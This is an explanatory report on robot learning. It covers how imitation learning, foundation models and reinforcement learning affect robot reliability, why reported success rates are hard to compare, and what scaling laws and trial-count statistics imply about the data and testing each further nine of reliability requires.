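# Whether more training data and robot foundation models make robots reliable enough for production work

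## How robots learn tasks and what production reliability means

In robot learning, engineers train a program to control a robot instead of writing out its movements by hand. Most industrial robots are still programmed by hand. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Such an arm is dependable but can do almost nothing else. A trained program can handle a crumpled shirt or a carton lying at an odd angle, but it fails more often, and roboticists disagree about how to make those failures rare enough for paid work.

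Roboticists call the trained program a policy. Many times a second, it takes in camera images and the positions of the robot's joints and outputs the next movements. Folding a cardboard box is a good example because two leading companies, Physical Intelligence and Generalist, have published results on it. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Physical Intelligence, describes a robot with three cameras and two arms, each with a simple gripper. The robot has to pick up a flattened cardboard sheet, fold it into a box, stick on a label and put the box in a crate. The policy sends the arms 50 commands a second.

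### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task once. The person may steer the robot's arms by remote control, or do the job with a hand-held or worn device that records the movements. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says the usual procedure is to steer the robot through the task hundreds of times and then train a model on the recordings.

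The training method is imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning. The computer gives the policy the camera images from one moment in a recording of a person doing the task, compares the movement the policy predicts with the one the person made, and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. It repeats this for a vast number of moments, but it doesn't check whether the robot can complete the task, such as folding a box.

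That omission matters once the robot works alone. Suppose a gripper closes slightly too far to the left and bends a flap. If the recordings don't include a flap bent that way, the policy has little to guide its next movement and is more likely to make another, bigger mistake. Roboticists call these compounding errors. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the company's own account of the same work, cites these errors as the reason that, with demonstrations alone, it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half the time but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

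### Foundation models and the stages of training

A policy trained only on box-folding recordings has to learn everything from them, including what cardboard looks like and how a gripper moves. A robot foundation model draws on much more data, because engineers train one large model on many tasks before adapting it to a particular robot and job. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now uses this approach.

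The best-known kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which is built on a model already trained on images and text. Anthropic describes VLAs as pretrained policies that turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm motions. Google DeepMind's newest model, introduced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), is a VLA. Training on images and text gives the model some idea of what a label or a crate is before it moves an arm. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) measured how much this helps. When the company left web images and text out of the training mixture, success at moving unfamiliar kinds of object into a drawer fell from 94% to 74%, while success at ordinary cleaning tasks barely changed (83% against 82%).

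Not every robot foundation model is a VLA. Generalist trains its models from scratch on recordings of physical activity, and other companies start from video generators or simulation. The category has also become looser recently. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked two general-purpose language models above every dedicated robot model on a robot-control index published in November.

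The box folder's training begins with pretraining on broad data. Amin and colleagues used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and types of robot. Generalist announced *GEN-1* in April 2026. The company pretrained it on more than half a million hours of recordings that it collected from people wearing low-cost devices, and none of that data came from robots.

Post-training comes next and usually starts with fine-tuning, in which engineers continue training the model on demonstrations of the specific job on the specific robot. Generalist says it needed about one hour of robot data per task. The same hour of data is far more useful when the model is pretrained. On box folding, Generalist reports success rates of 13% for a model with no pretraining, 81% for GEN-0, its pretrained model of November 2025, and 99% for GEN-1.

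The robot then improves through practice. In reinforcement learning, engineers improve a policy using the measured success or failure of its own attempts. For each round of box practice, Amin and colleagues collected 600 attempts that the robot made alone and 360 in which an expert could take over by remote control and correct a mistake. They trained a second model to estimate how far the robot was from finishing. They tagged movements "positive" if they improved the estimate enough and "negative" if they did not, then trained the policy on all the movements and their tags. When the robot is working, the policy is instructed to produce "positive" movements. After two rounds, the robot finished about twice as many boxes an hour as before, and it succeeded about 90% of the time at folding and at labelling.

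The stages overlap in practice. Amin and colleagues already used the tags during pretraining, and Generalist combined a larger dataset with reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model. The increase from 81% to 99% therefore cannot be credited to data alone.

### What a success rate leaves out

Generalist's 99% and Physical Intelligence's 90% are not comparable, because a success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion, and the two companies used different criteria. Generalist says that the definition of success in robotics is "task-specific, workflow-specific, and ultimately user-defined".

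Amin and colleagues count an attempt to fold a box as a success if a finished box is on the stack within 600 seconds, even if the robot has to retry. Flattened boxes sometimes stick together, so the robot lifts two and has to put one back, or it folds a box badly and starts again. Running out of time was the most common cause of failure, but the limit is still generous. A packing station that handles 150 items an hour has 24 seconds for each, so a box that took nine minutes would pass the test but hold up the station.

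Partial credit can change the success rate even more. In its π0.5 tests, Physical Intelligence averaged success over subtasks, such as the percentage of objects that ended up in the right place. The robot maker Figure used a much stricter rule in September 2026, when it tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese news report on the trial, all 13 to 15 toys had to be in the basket or the attempt failed. If a robot has a 94% chance of putting away each toy, independent of the others, it will average 94% with partial credit but clear a room of 14 toys only about 42% of the time.

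Figure also counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure. Others vary in how they count human help, and a run with no interventions can still include failures. Rivière and Denain describe a 24-hour run in which a robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins with no human help and a 99.4% success rate, which means about five failures that nobody stepped in to fix. The opposite can happen in order packing, where a firm that uses Physical Intelligence's models keeps a remote team to step in when a robot gets stuck. A parcel packed with that help still reaches its buyer, so the firm could reasonably count it as a success even though the robot didn't complete the task alone.

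A success rate also depends on whether the objects and the place were in the training data. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success and harder items such as jeans with 75%. Companies often use "zero-shot" for tests on something new, but what is new can vary. In Figure's trial, the homes, toys, towels and bedding were all unfamiliar, but Figure had trained the model on each of the three tasks in other places. Rivière and Denain advise assuming no transfer to new settings unless somebody has shown it.

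Finally, demonstrating a high success rate takes a long run. Generalist shows GEN-1 folding 200 boxes in a row without intervention. Even if every box was good, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would have such a streak about 13% of the time, so the streak doesn't show whether the true rate is 99% or 99.9%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 99.9% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Showing 99.99% takes about 30,000, or 25 eight-hour shifts at 150 tasks an hour.

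宋 (2026) reports in the Chinese news story *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that a humanoid robot running Gemini Robotics 2.5 reached 96% at sorting car parts for Mercedes-Benz. The robot picks metal brackets from a bin and places them in containers in the order the production line needs. The companies have not disclosed how long the task takes, how many trials they ran or how fast the line moves. Outsiders also cannot tell from the 96% figure whether one bracket in 25 went wrong or one whole container in 25.

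### Counting in nines

Engineers describe high success rates by counting nines, so 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and 99.99% is four. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. A robot that does 150 tasks an hour, a pace within the range Physical Intelligence charts for order packing, does 1,200 tasks in an eight-hour shift.

| Success rate | Failures per shift | Average working time between failures |
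|---|---|---|
| 90% | 120 | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 12 | 40 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 99.99% | about 1 in eight shifts | 67 hours |

Early gains in reliability prevent the most failures. Going from 90% to 99% removes 108 failures a shift, while going from 99.9% to 99.99% removes about one. Whether preventing that one failure is worth paying for depends on how much the failure costs. Suppose a worker needs two minutes to clear each failure. At 90%, clearing failures takes four hours of the worker's shift, so the work is hardly automated. At 99% it takes 24 minutes, and one person could look after many robots.

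Production reliability is the success rate a robot needs to be worth using for paid work, and it varies by setting. In a warehouse, a robot that cannot handle an item can call for help, and little is lost. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimated that deployed picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. O’Shei (2026) points out in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics* that on an assembly line, one dropped bracket halts the station and backs up the whole line, so manufacturers want thousands of consecutive cycles without an error that needs a person. In a home, a badly folded towel hardly matters, and Rivière and Denain think a robot that did laundry and cleaning with better than 90% reliability would open a large market. The difficulty is that every home is different and keeps changing. For household tasks where mistakes are dangerous, especially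 cooking, 90% would be too low.

### Steady improvement or a plateau

One of the two main views of what happens as companies collect more data is that success rates will keep rising, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, as datasets and models grow. The best short argument for this view is the record so far. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a comparison that held task-specific training at 5.6 hours and varied only the pretraining data. More pretraining gave higher average success on real robots. The order-packing firm also reports better speed and reliability with each new generation of Physical Intelligence's models, and no sign of a slowdown. Both companies have something to sell, but the GEN-0 comparison does isolate the effect of data. Generalist itself notes that the highest success rates, up to 99% in certain cases, appeared only when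 it added ample data for the specific task.

The other view is that the gains level off at a failure rate that remains however much data of the same kind engineers add. Lowering that rate further would take something else, such as practice, a sense of touch or a workplace arranged around the robot. This view rests on compounding errors. Demonstrations mostly show people doing the job well, but the remaining failures begin in situations that the robot's own mistakes create. A hundred times as many recordings of good folds may still contain very few bent flaps. Supporters of the first view can answer that a large and varied enough dataset will include many recoveries, and Generalist reports that GEN-1 recovers from mishaps well outside its training data.

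Robots can also learn from recordings of their own attempts, which they produce all day at work. So even if adding demonstrations eventually stopped reducing the failure rate, these recordings might still reduce it. But useful failures become rarer as the robot improves. At a 99.99% success rate and 150 tasks an hour, a company would need more than 8,000 eight-hour robot shifts to collect a thousand failures.

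## What scaling laws imply about the cost of each further nine

Whether success rates keep climbing or level off depends on the shape of the curve that links failures to data. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to such a curve, and the most common one is a power law:

f = βN^(−α)

Here f is the failure rate and N is the amount of training data, such as the number of demonstrations, hours or recording locations. Researchers fit the constants β and α to test results. β sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast the failure rate falls as data grows.

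### The price of a nine

Under the formula, multiplying the data by r divides the failure rate by r^α. Each further nine means dividing the failure rate by 10, which takes 10^(1/α) times as much data. The last column below is for a hypothetical robot that reaches 90% success with 1,000 hours of data.

| Exponent α | Data multiplier for each nine | Hours needed for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100,000 |
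| 0.5 | 100 | 10 million |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 100 billion |

Generalist's dataset of half a million hours would be more than enough for the top row, a twentieth of what the middle row requires, and a negligible fraction of what the bottom row requires.

Classical statistics predicts exponents of 0.5 or 1 for models with a limited number of parameters. Hutter (2021) points out in *Learning Curve Theory* that the exponents measured for large neural networks are smaller. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found exponents from 0.06 to 0.72 on three simulated robot tasks, so the top row looks optimistic.

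Engineers can also lower β, for instance with cleaner demonstrations. At α = 0.5, halving β cuts the data needed for any given success rate to a quarter, but each further nine still takes 100 times as much data as the last. Generalist's box-folding gains from pretraining could reflect a lower β, a higher α or both. A comparison at a single amount of task data cannot distinguish these possibilities.

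Training on more data usually requires a larger model. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which one part of a model's error shrinks with model size and another shrinks with data. If both exponents were 0.5, cutting both parts tenfold would take 100 times the data and a model 100 times as large. Training computation grows roughly with the product of the two, so it would increase 10,000 times. The formula describes a model's prediction error, which is only loosely related to a robot's failure rate.

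### A floor under the failure rate

The plateau view adds one term to the power law:

f = f∞ + βN^(−α)

The new term, f∞, is a floor on the failure rate that more data of the same kind cannot lower. Suppose α is 0.5 and the power-law part of the failure rate is 10% at N = 100. The table compares a robot with no floor to one with a 0.5% floor.

| N | Failure rate, no floor | Failure rate, 0.5% floor |
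|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.51% |

The floor only raises the data needed for 99% success from 10,000 to 40,000, an increase a company might attribute to the task being hard. But with that floor, no amount of data is enough for 99.9%.

Tests that stop near 90% success cannot distinguish these two robots, because their failure rates differ by only half a percentage point at that level. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, calculates that the margin of error near 90% success is about 19 percentage points either way with 10 trials and 6 with 100. Tests on physical robots are often small too. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), an influential early experiment, scored each policy on 40 trials.

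Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, calculate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy. By the same method, distinguishing failure rates of 10% and 10.5% would take about 58,000 trials each. At N = 1,000,000, where the rates are 0.1% and 0.6%, it would take about 2,200 each, so a floor is easier to detect when the robot's failure rate is already close to it.

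Extrapolating from early results doesn't reveal whether the failure rate will plateau. If researchers tested the robot with the 0.5% floor at N = 25 and N = 100 and measured its failure rates perfectly, they would get 20.5% and 10.5%. A pure power law through those points has an exponent of 0.48, close to the true 0.5. It predicts a failure rate of 0.12% at N = 1,000,000, but the true rate is 0.6%, about five times as high. A good power-law fit to success rates below 90% is therefore compatible with both steady improvement and a plateau.

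### What could cause a floor, and what could lower it

A robot's hardware can set a floor on its failure rate. If a gripper loses its hold once in 200 attempts whatever the policy does, the failure rate cannot fall below 0.5% until somebody repairs or replaces the gripper. Missing information can also set a floor, because a policy cannot correct an error that the robot's sensors don't detect.

Xu and colleagues measured a related limit in a simulated arm inserting a square peg into a hole. They found that the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate grew faster than exponentially as the clearance between peg and hole approached a limit, which was 2.35 mm in the basic setup. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it to 3.85 mm, and reducing the variety of starting positions, shapes and sizes lowered it to 1.00 mm.

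The limit also depended on the demonstrations. The cautious scripted demonstrator in the basic setup made two extra alignment movements at the mouth of the hole. It succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm clearance, but its demonstrations paired similar-looking views with different movements. A more direct demonstrator succeeded only about half the time. When Xu and colleagues trained the policy only on that demonstrator's successes, the limit fell to 1.27 mm.

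This limit is a clearance in millimetres, not a failure rate, and Xu and colleagues located it partly by extrapolating their fitted curves. It still matters for production, because a robot could not do a job with a tighter clearance however many similar demonstrations a company bought. A camera or a better way of demonstrating might make the job possible.

The model can limit how much more data helps. When Xu and colleagues trained a small network to roll a ball to a target, more data brought no predictable improvement, but a larger network on the same task followed a power law almost exactly. In Novikov's formula, part of the error depends on model size, so adding data cannot reduce the error below that amount unless engineers also enlarge the model. A model that forgets old skills as it learns new ones also stops improving, at a level that depends on the balance between learning and forgetting.

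Gaps in the data also put a floor under the failure rate. Suppose crushed cartons make up 0.5% of a packing robot's work, but none of its training data shows them or teaches it to handle them. The robot would still fail on that 0.5% after another million recordings of intact cartons, while a modest number of recordings of crushed ones might prevent most of those failures. This is why the definition of a floor refers to data of the same kind.

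### Why rare situations slow progress

Even if the data covers every situation, it contains few examples of the rare ones. If a robot fails once in 100 attempts and its failures are split equally among 20 causes, each cause comes up once in 2,000 attempts. Recording 10,000 more attempts at random would then yield about five examples of each, along with 9,900 recordings of things the robot can already do. When the same robot was failing one time in ten for a single reason, 10,000 recordings would have contained 1,000 examples of that problem.

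Hutter formalised this reasoning with a very simple learner. Each situation k comes up at random with a fixed probability p_k. The learner memorises the right response to each situation it has seen and fails in every new one. After N examples, the chance that it has never seen situation k is (1 − p_k)^N. The expected failure rate on the next attempt is therefore the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)^N over all situations.

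The result depends on how evenly the probabilities are spread. With 100 equally common situations, the failure rate after N examples is 0.99^N, so it falls exponentially. The learner reaches 90% reliability after about 230 examples, 99% after 460 and 99.9% after 690. Each further nine requires about 230 more examples, whereas under a power law it would require multiplying the size of the dataset.

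Many real collections are much less even, with a few very common items and a long tail of rarer ones. Statisticians call this a Zipf distribution when the frequencies follow a power law. Suppose the k-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to 1/k². After N examples, the learner has probably seen the situations with frequencies above about 1/N, which are roughly the first √N on the list. The remaining situations have a combined frequency of about 1/√N, so the failure rate falls as N^(−0.5). For the next nine, the learner has to get ten times further down the list, where situations are 100 times rarer, so it needs 100 times as much data.

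More generally, if frequencies are proportional to 1/k^(1+s), the exponent α is s/(1+s). The tail above has s = 1. A heavier tail with s = 1/3 gives α = 0.25, the value in the bottom row of the first table. α is always below 1 for tails of this form, so each further nine requires more than ten times the data.

A network may need more than one example to learn a skill. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that it needs a threshold number of examples for each skill, and derives the same exponent. A higher threshold increases the total amount of data needed, but each further nine still multiplies that amount by the same factor. The researchers tested the idea on 500 small logic puzzles whose frequencies followed a tail with s = 0.4. Networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the average error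 declined smoothly. The predicted exponent for that tail is 0.29, which means that reducing the error tenfold takes about 3,200 times as much data.

The long-tail account has some independent support. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law tail of subtasks from a model of how data forms clusters, whereas Michaud and colleagues had to assume one. Novikov notes that researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work had separately reached the same formula for the exponent. However, he shows that other mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so a power law in robot results doesn't prove that rare situations are the cause.

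Hutter calls his learner "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", mainly because it cannot generalise. If a robot can handle a bent flap after seeing one bent differently, a single example covers many situations, and the robot learns to handle rare ones faster. The case for foundation models depends largely on that ability, which Hutter's mathematics doesn't measure.

The tail of rare situations may also end, and errors would then fall faster than a power law predicts. When Hutter applied his learner to the first 20,469 words of a book, its error followed a power law at first, then fell faster because the text contained a finite number of different words. A fenced-off packing station with a dozen box sizes is more like that text than a home is. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), success on one task rose from 27% with 50 demonstrations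 to 44% with 100 and 100% with 297. A power law through the first two results would have predicted failures in 37% of attempts at 297 demonstrations, but there were none in 100 attempts. One narrow task is thin evidence, but it shows that a power law fitted to early results can overestimate failures as well as underestimate them.

Companies can also choose which situations to collect data on. With the 1/k² tail, covering ten times as many situations takes about ten times as many demonstrations if people can stage each one deliberately, so each further nine would need 10 times the data instead of the 100 times needed with random collection.

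Novikov worked out the best training mix for a learner like Hutter's. In his example, four situations make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the work. With only five training examples, the best mix leaves out the rarest situation. With ten, the rarest should get about 14% of the examples, nearly three times its share of the work. That mix gives an expected failure rate of 4.0%, against 6.8% for random collection. As the number of examples grows, the best mix approaches equal shares for all four situations. To use this method, engineers have to know what the rare situations are and be able to reproduce them.

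### How long a test has to run

Rare failures are hard to count and hard to learn from because few trials contain one. If a robot's true failure rate is f, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. After a run with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on f is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

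Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. For robots it gives these minimum tests:

| Success rate to show | Trials without a failure | At 150 tasks an hour | At ten minutes a task |
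|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 2 hours | 50 hours |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 20 hours | 500 hours |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 200 hours | 5,000 hours |

Research papers seldom come near these numbers. Gao and colleagues calculate that a robot that completes 20 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 13.9%, and after 50 such trials the rate could still be 5.8%. The perfect score over 100 attempts with 297 demonstrations is compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. Some papers don't include enough information for this calculation. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands state how many trials were used to calculate a success rate.

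The table also understates how good a robot has to be to pass. A robot with a true success rate of exactly 99.9% has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. For an even chance, it needs a true rate of about 99.98%. Testers can allow some failures if they run more trials. Showing 99.9% takes about 4,700 trials with one failure and 6,300 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026) explains, for simulated policies, that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the permitted one.

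Measuring a failure rate takes longer than showing that it is below some limit. To get within about 20% of the true rate, testers need to see around 100 failures, which means 100,000 trials for a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time. To see whether the scaling curve flattens by that point, they would need tests that large at several dataset sizes.

Automation can supply many of the trials. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, a system that automatically resets the scene and scores the robot. It ran about 850 drawer-opening and drawer-closing trials a day on one robot cell. At that pace, 3,000 trials take three and a half days. Its developers began using the scorer once it was more than 95% accurate, which is accurate enough to compare ordinary policies. But if a robot succeeds 99.9% of the time, a scorer that is wrong 5% of the time makes about 50 mistakes for every real failure, so people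 or extra sensors would have to check its scores.

These calculations assume independent trials under the conditions of the eventual job. Three thousand boxes from one batch, folded by one robot under the same lights, are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent trials, and little evidence of how the robot would perform in a different warehouse. The result also applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. A company that retrains its model every week can test each version for at most 168 hours per robot, less than the 200 hours needed to show a 99.99% success rate at 150 tasks an hour. Ten robots running the same version could finish the test in 20 hours.

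## Controlled experiments on the number and variety of demonstrations

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one feature of the training data, such as the number of places it comes from, and keep everything else fixed. The result shows which kind of additional data reduces failures. These experiments are slow with real robots because people have to record the demonstrations and watch each trained policy attempt the task. The best-known one is in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, for which Lin, Hu and colleagues recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and scored more than 15,000 attempts by a real robot arm.

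### Variety against quantity

Most of the results come from two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it down on a coaster. In the other, it puts a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. Lin and colleagues recorded about 110 usable demonstrations of each task in each of 32 places, with different objects in every place. They trained policies on data from 1 to 32 of these places, then tested them with new objects in eight new places. The testers ran the policies in shuffled order so they did not know which one they were scoring.

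The researchers also varied how many demonstrations they used from each place, which allows a comparison at equal amounts of data. Every policy in this table learned from about 450 demonstrations. The scores give partial credit for each step, and 1 is perfect.

| Training places | Demonstrations in each | Score, pouring | Score, mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
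| 16 | 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The score on the mouse task more than doubled, to 0.85, when the recordings were spread over 32 places instead of four. Using every recording from those 32 places, eight times as many, raised it only to 0.92.

In another test, Lin and colleagues kept 16 places and 64 sets of objects and varied only the number of demonstrations. The mouse score rose from 0.29 with 64 demonstrations to 0.66 with 800, then stopped rising, and was 0.63 with 6,400. A learner that memorises situations, like the one Hutter analysed, would level off in a similar way, because it learns nothing from repeats of a familiar situation.

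The researchers concluded that about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places is enough for tasks of this difficulty. They tested this approach on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data for these two tasks in an afternoon. Across the four tasks, success rates in new places ranged from 85% to 92.5%. Each figure comes from 40 attempts, so even the best result, 37 successes, is compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 97%.

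In most later experiments, variety also mattered more than number. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) describes policies each trained on 1,000 demonstrations, drawn from between 10 and 1,000 simulated worlds. Performance in 100 unseen scenes improved steadily as the number of worlds grew. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a paper about a video dataset of skilled work, cites a similar result for real homes, where performance generally improved as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104.

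Variety also helps in pretraining. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) took three equally large pretraining samples from a collection of over a million demonstrations. The first came from a limited set of scenes, the second contained only the tasks most relevant to the tests, and the third drew on the whole collection. After identical fine-tuning on four real-robot tasks, the average scores were 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 respectively. The third sample produced the highest score even though it contained fewer examples of the skills the tests required.

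The one contrary result comes from *MolmoB0T* (2026), which trained policies on 50,000 simulated demonstrations and found that adding environments had little effect, while adding demonstrations improved picking on a real robot. The real tests covered six objects in a single workroom, with five attempts each, so they could hardly have detected a benefit from varied environments. The paper's own explanation is that varied shapes and contacts matter more than varied scenery.

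That explanation would suit a robot that works at one packing station and never has to work in a new room. Lin and colleagues ran the closest test to this situation, keeping the place fixed and changing only the objects. Scores on new computer mice rose from 0.80 with 8 training objects to 0.93 with 32. When the researchers kept the mouse the same and changed the place, scores rose from 0.60 with 8 training places to 0.87 with 32.

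### Forecasting the next nines

Lin and colleagues found that the gap between a policy's score and a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of training places, objects or place-object pairs. The exponents ranged from 0.446 to 0.844, so reducing the gap tenfold takes 15 to 175 times as many places, objects or pairs. They forecast that reaching a score of 0.99 on the mouse task, with new objects in new places, would take 1,191 pairs, but they did not test this.

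The underlying scores give an exponent of about 0.68. Each tenfold reduction in the gap to a perfect score would take 29 times as many pairs, and reaching a score of 0.999 would take about 35,000 pairs. At 50 demonstrations per pair, the task of putting a mouse on a pad would need more than 1.7 million demonstrations.

An average score of 0.99 on the mouse task is compatible with any failure rate from zero to 6%. The task has a maximum of six points, so a robot with that score loses an average of 0.06 points per attempt. Some one-point losses count as failures, such as pushing the mouse a long way before grasping it, but others don't, such as leaving the mouse partly off the pad.

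The forecast also depends on a curve that fits the ends of the data badly. It puts the gap at 1.26 for a single pair, although the gap cannot exceed 1, and at 0.12 for 32 pairs, where the measured gap was 0.08. Between 8 and 32 pairs the gap shrank from 0.44 to 0.08, an exponent of about 1.2. If that pace continued, about 170 pairs would be enough for a score of 0.99. But some error may remain however much data is added, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, and that could put 0.99 out of reach. With six data points, they could not justify including such a floor in the fit. Their results are therefore compatible with needing 170 pairs, needing 1,191, or never reaching 0.99.

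In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with different kinds of object instead of different examples of one kind. They trained 76 policies on two real-robot tasks, throwing away a named item and fetching a named drink, and tested each policy in 480 attempts with unseen objects. They fitted four types of curve to the gap. An exponential fitted best on both tasks, a curve with a floor came next, and the pure power law did worse.

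Wu and colleagues describe this as saturation, but the two best-fitting curves give opposite predictions. The exponential implies that each further nine takes the same number of additional kinds of object, far fewer than a power law would require, while the curve with a floor implies that some nines are unreachable. The study tested five dataset sizes, from 1 to 16 kinds of object, which is too few to show which curve is right. The score also rewards speed, so a floor could mean that the robot stays slow rather than that it keeps failing. Success rates on the study's four tasks were between 87% and 92%.

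An experiment on a low-cost arm shows that early trends can be misleading. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained several policies to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds while ignoring two red balls. The table gives the number of successes in 40 attempts for ACT, a policy with no robot pretraining, and for Physical Intelligence's pretrained π0.5.

| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 |
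|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 16 |
| 25 | 11 | 28 |
| 50 | 18 | 27 |
| 100 | 37 | 30 |
| 200 | 35 | 29 |

A power law fitted to ACT's first three results predicts about 17 failures at 100 demonstrations, but there were only three. One reason is that a failure rate cannot exceed 100%, so if a policy starts with almost no successes, its curve is nearly flat at first. An exponent fitted to that part overestimates how much data later progress requires. But the next doubling of the data did not improve ACT further, so an exponent fitted to the steepest part of its curve would have been just as inaccurate.

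Pretraining helped a lot with 12 or 25 demonstrations but made no measurable difference with 100 or 200. With 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 got its gripper around the ball in 37 or 38 of 40 attempts but carried the ball in only 28 to 31. Its performance therefore plateaued because of problems with grasping, which more demonstrations of the same kind did not solve.

Cowling warns that insufficient training could also explain the plateaus. Every model of a given type trained for the same number of steps, so a model with 200 demonstrations was trained on each image about one-seventeenth as often as a model with 12. Lin and colleagues trained longer on larger datasets, which makes this explanation less likely for their plateau at 800 demonstrations. Chance also affects results of this size. When Cowling ran the same trained model twice on the same ten ball positions, the number of successes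 differed by two on average.

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers to find a typical exponent. They fitted a separate curve to each set of results and averaged the exponents. The last column below gives the increase in data needed to cut failures tenfold if the failure rate has no floor.

| Results included | Number of curves | Average exponent | Data multiplier |
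|---|---|---|---|
| All | 131 | 0.276 | 4,200 |
| Real robots | 24 | 0.357 | 630 |
| Familiar tasks | 15 | 0.389 | 370 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 27 | 0.155 | 2.8 million |

The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is consistent with the other evidence, but the averages are rough. Each curve had three adjustable constants, and many sets of results had only three data points, which such a curve can fit almost regardless of their values. Sartor and Thompson also focused on exponents between 0 and 1, which leaves out cases where more data made performance worse and cases where failures fell fastest. The best success rates in the papers averaged 67%. Sartor and Thompson note that industrial and home use often requires 99% or more, and that a power law makes such levels hard to reach.

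Nearly all of these measurements come from success rates below 95%, where a minimum failure rate of half a percent would be undetectable. The clearest exception is in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, which reports success in all 100 attempts with 297 demonstrations, but only at normal speed. At double speed, success was not strongly linked to the number of demonstrations, although the program that produced the demonstrations still succeeded 80% of the time at 2.25 times normal speed. A company that needed faster cycles would have gained little from recording more demonstrations at the original speed.

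In *Real2Worlds2Real*, the performance of a policy trained by imitation alone levelled off as the researchers added demonstrations in a fixed set of worlds, but rose again when they added corrections of the policy's failures.

### The cost of precision

Production work often repeats one task in one place, where the difficulty is meeting a tight tolerance rather than handling an unfamiliar room. Xu and colleagues studied this case in simulation by training more than 100 policies on three tasks: inserting a peg, stacking two slender blocks and rolling a ball to a target. For each task, they varied the amount of data and the precision required. The exponent for peg insertion fell steeply as the clearance shrank.

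| Clearance | Exponent | Data multiplier for each further nine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 25 |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 53 |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 110 |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 720 |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 180,000 |

A company could plausibly pay for enough demonstrations to gain another nine of reliability at 10 mm, but not at 4 mm. Stacking was harder still. Even with the widest blocks, the exponent was 0.26, so each additional nine would take about 7,000 times as much data.

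Xu and colleagues summarise the effect of tolerance with a second formula, where N is the number of demonstrations needed for a chosen success rate and P is the clearance:

log N = m/(P − c) + n

Here m and n are fitted constants, and c is the clearance limit from the previous section, 2.35 mm in the basic setup. As P approaches c, the fraction 1/(P − c) grows without bound, and N grows much faster because the formula gives its logarithm. The fraction is 0.13 at 10 mm, 0.27 at 6 mm, 0.61 at 4 mm and 1.54 at 3 mm. If tightening the clearance from 10 mm to 6 mm multiplies the data needed by 10, tightening it further to 4 mm would multiply it by another 200, and to 3 mm by another 3 million.

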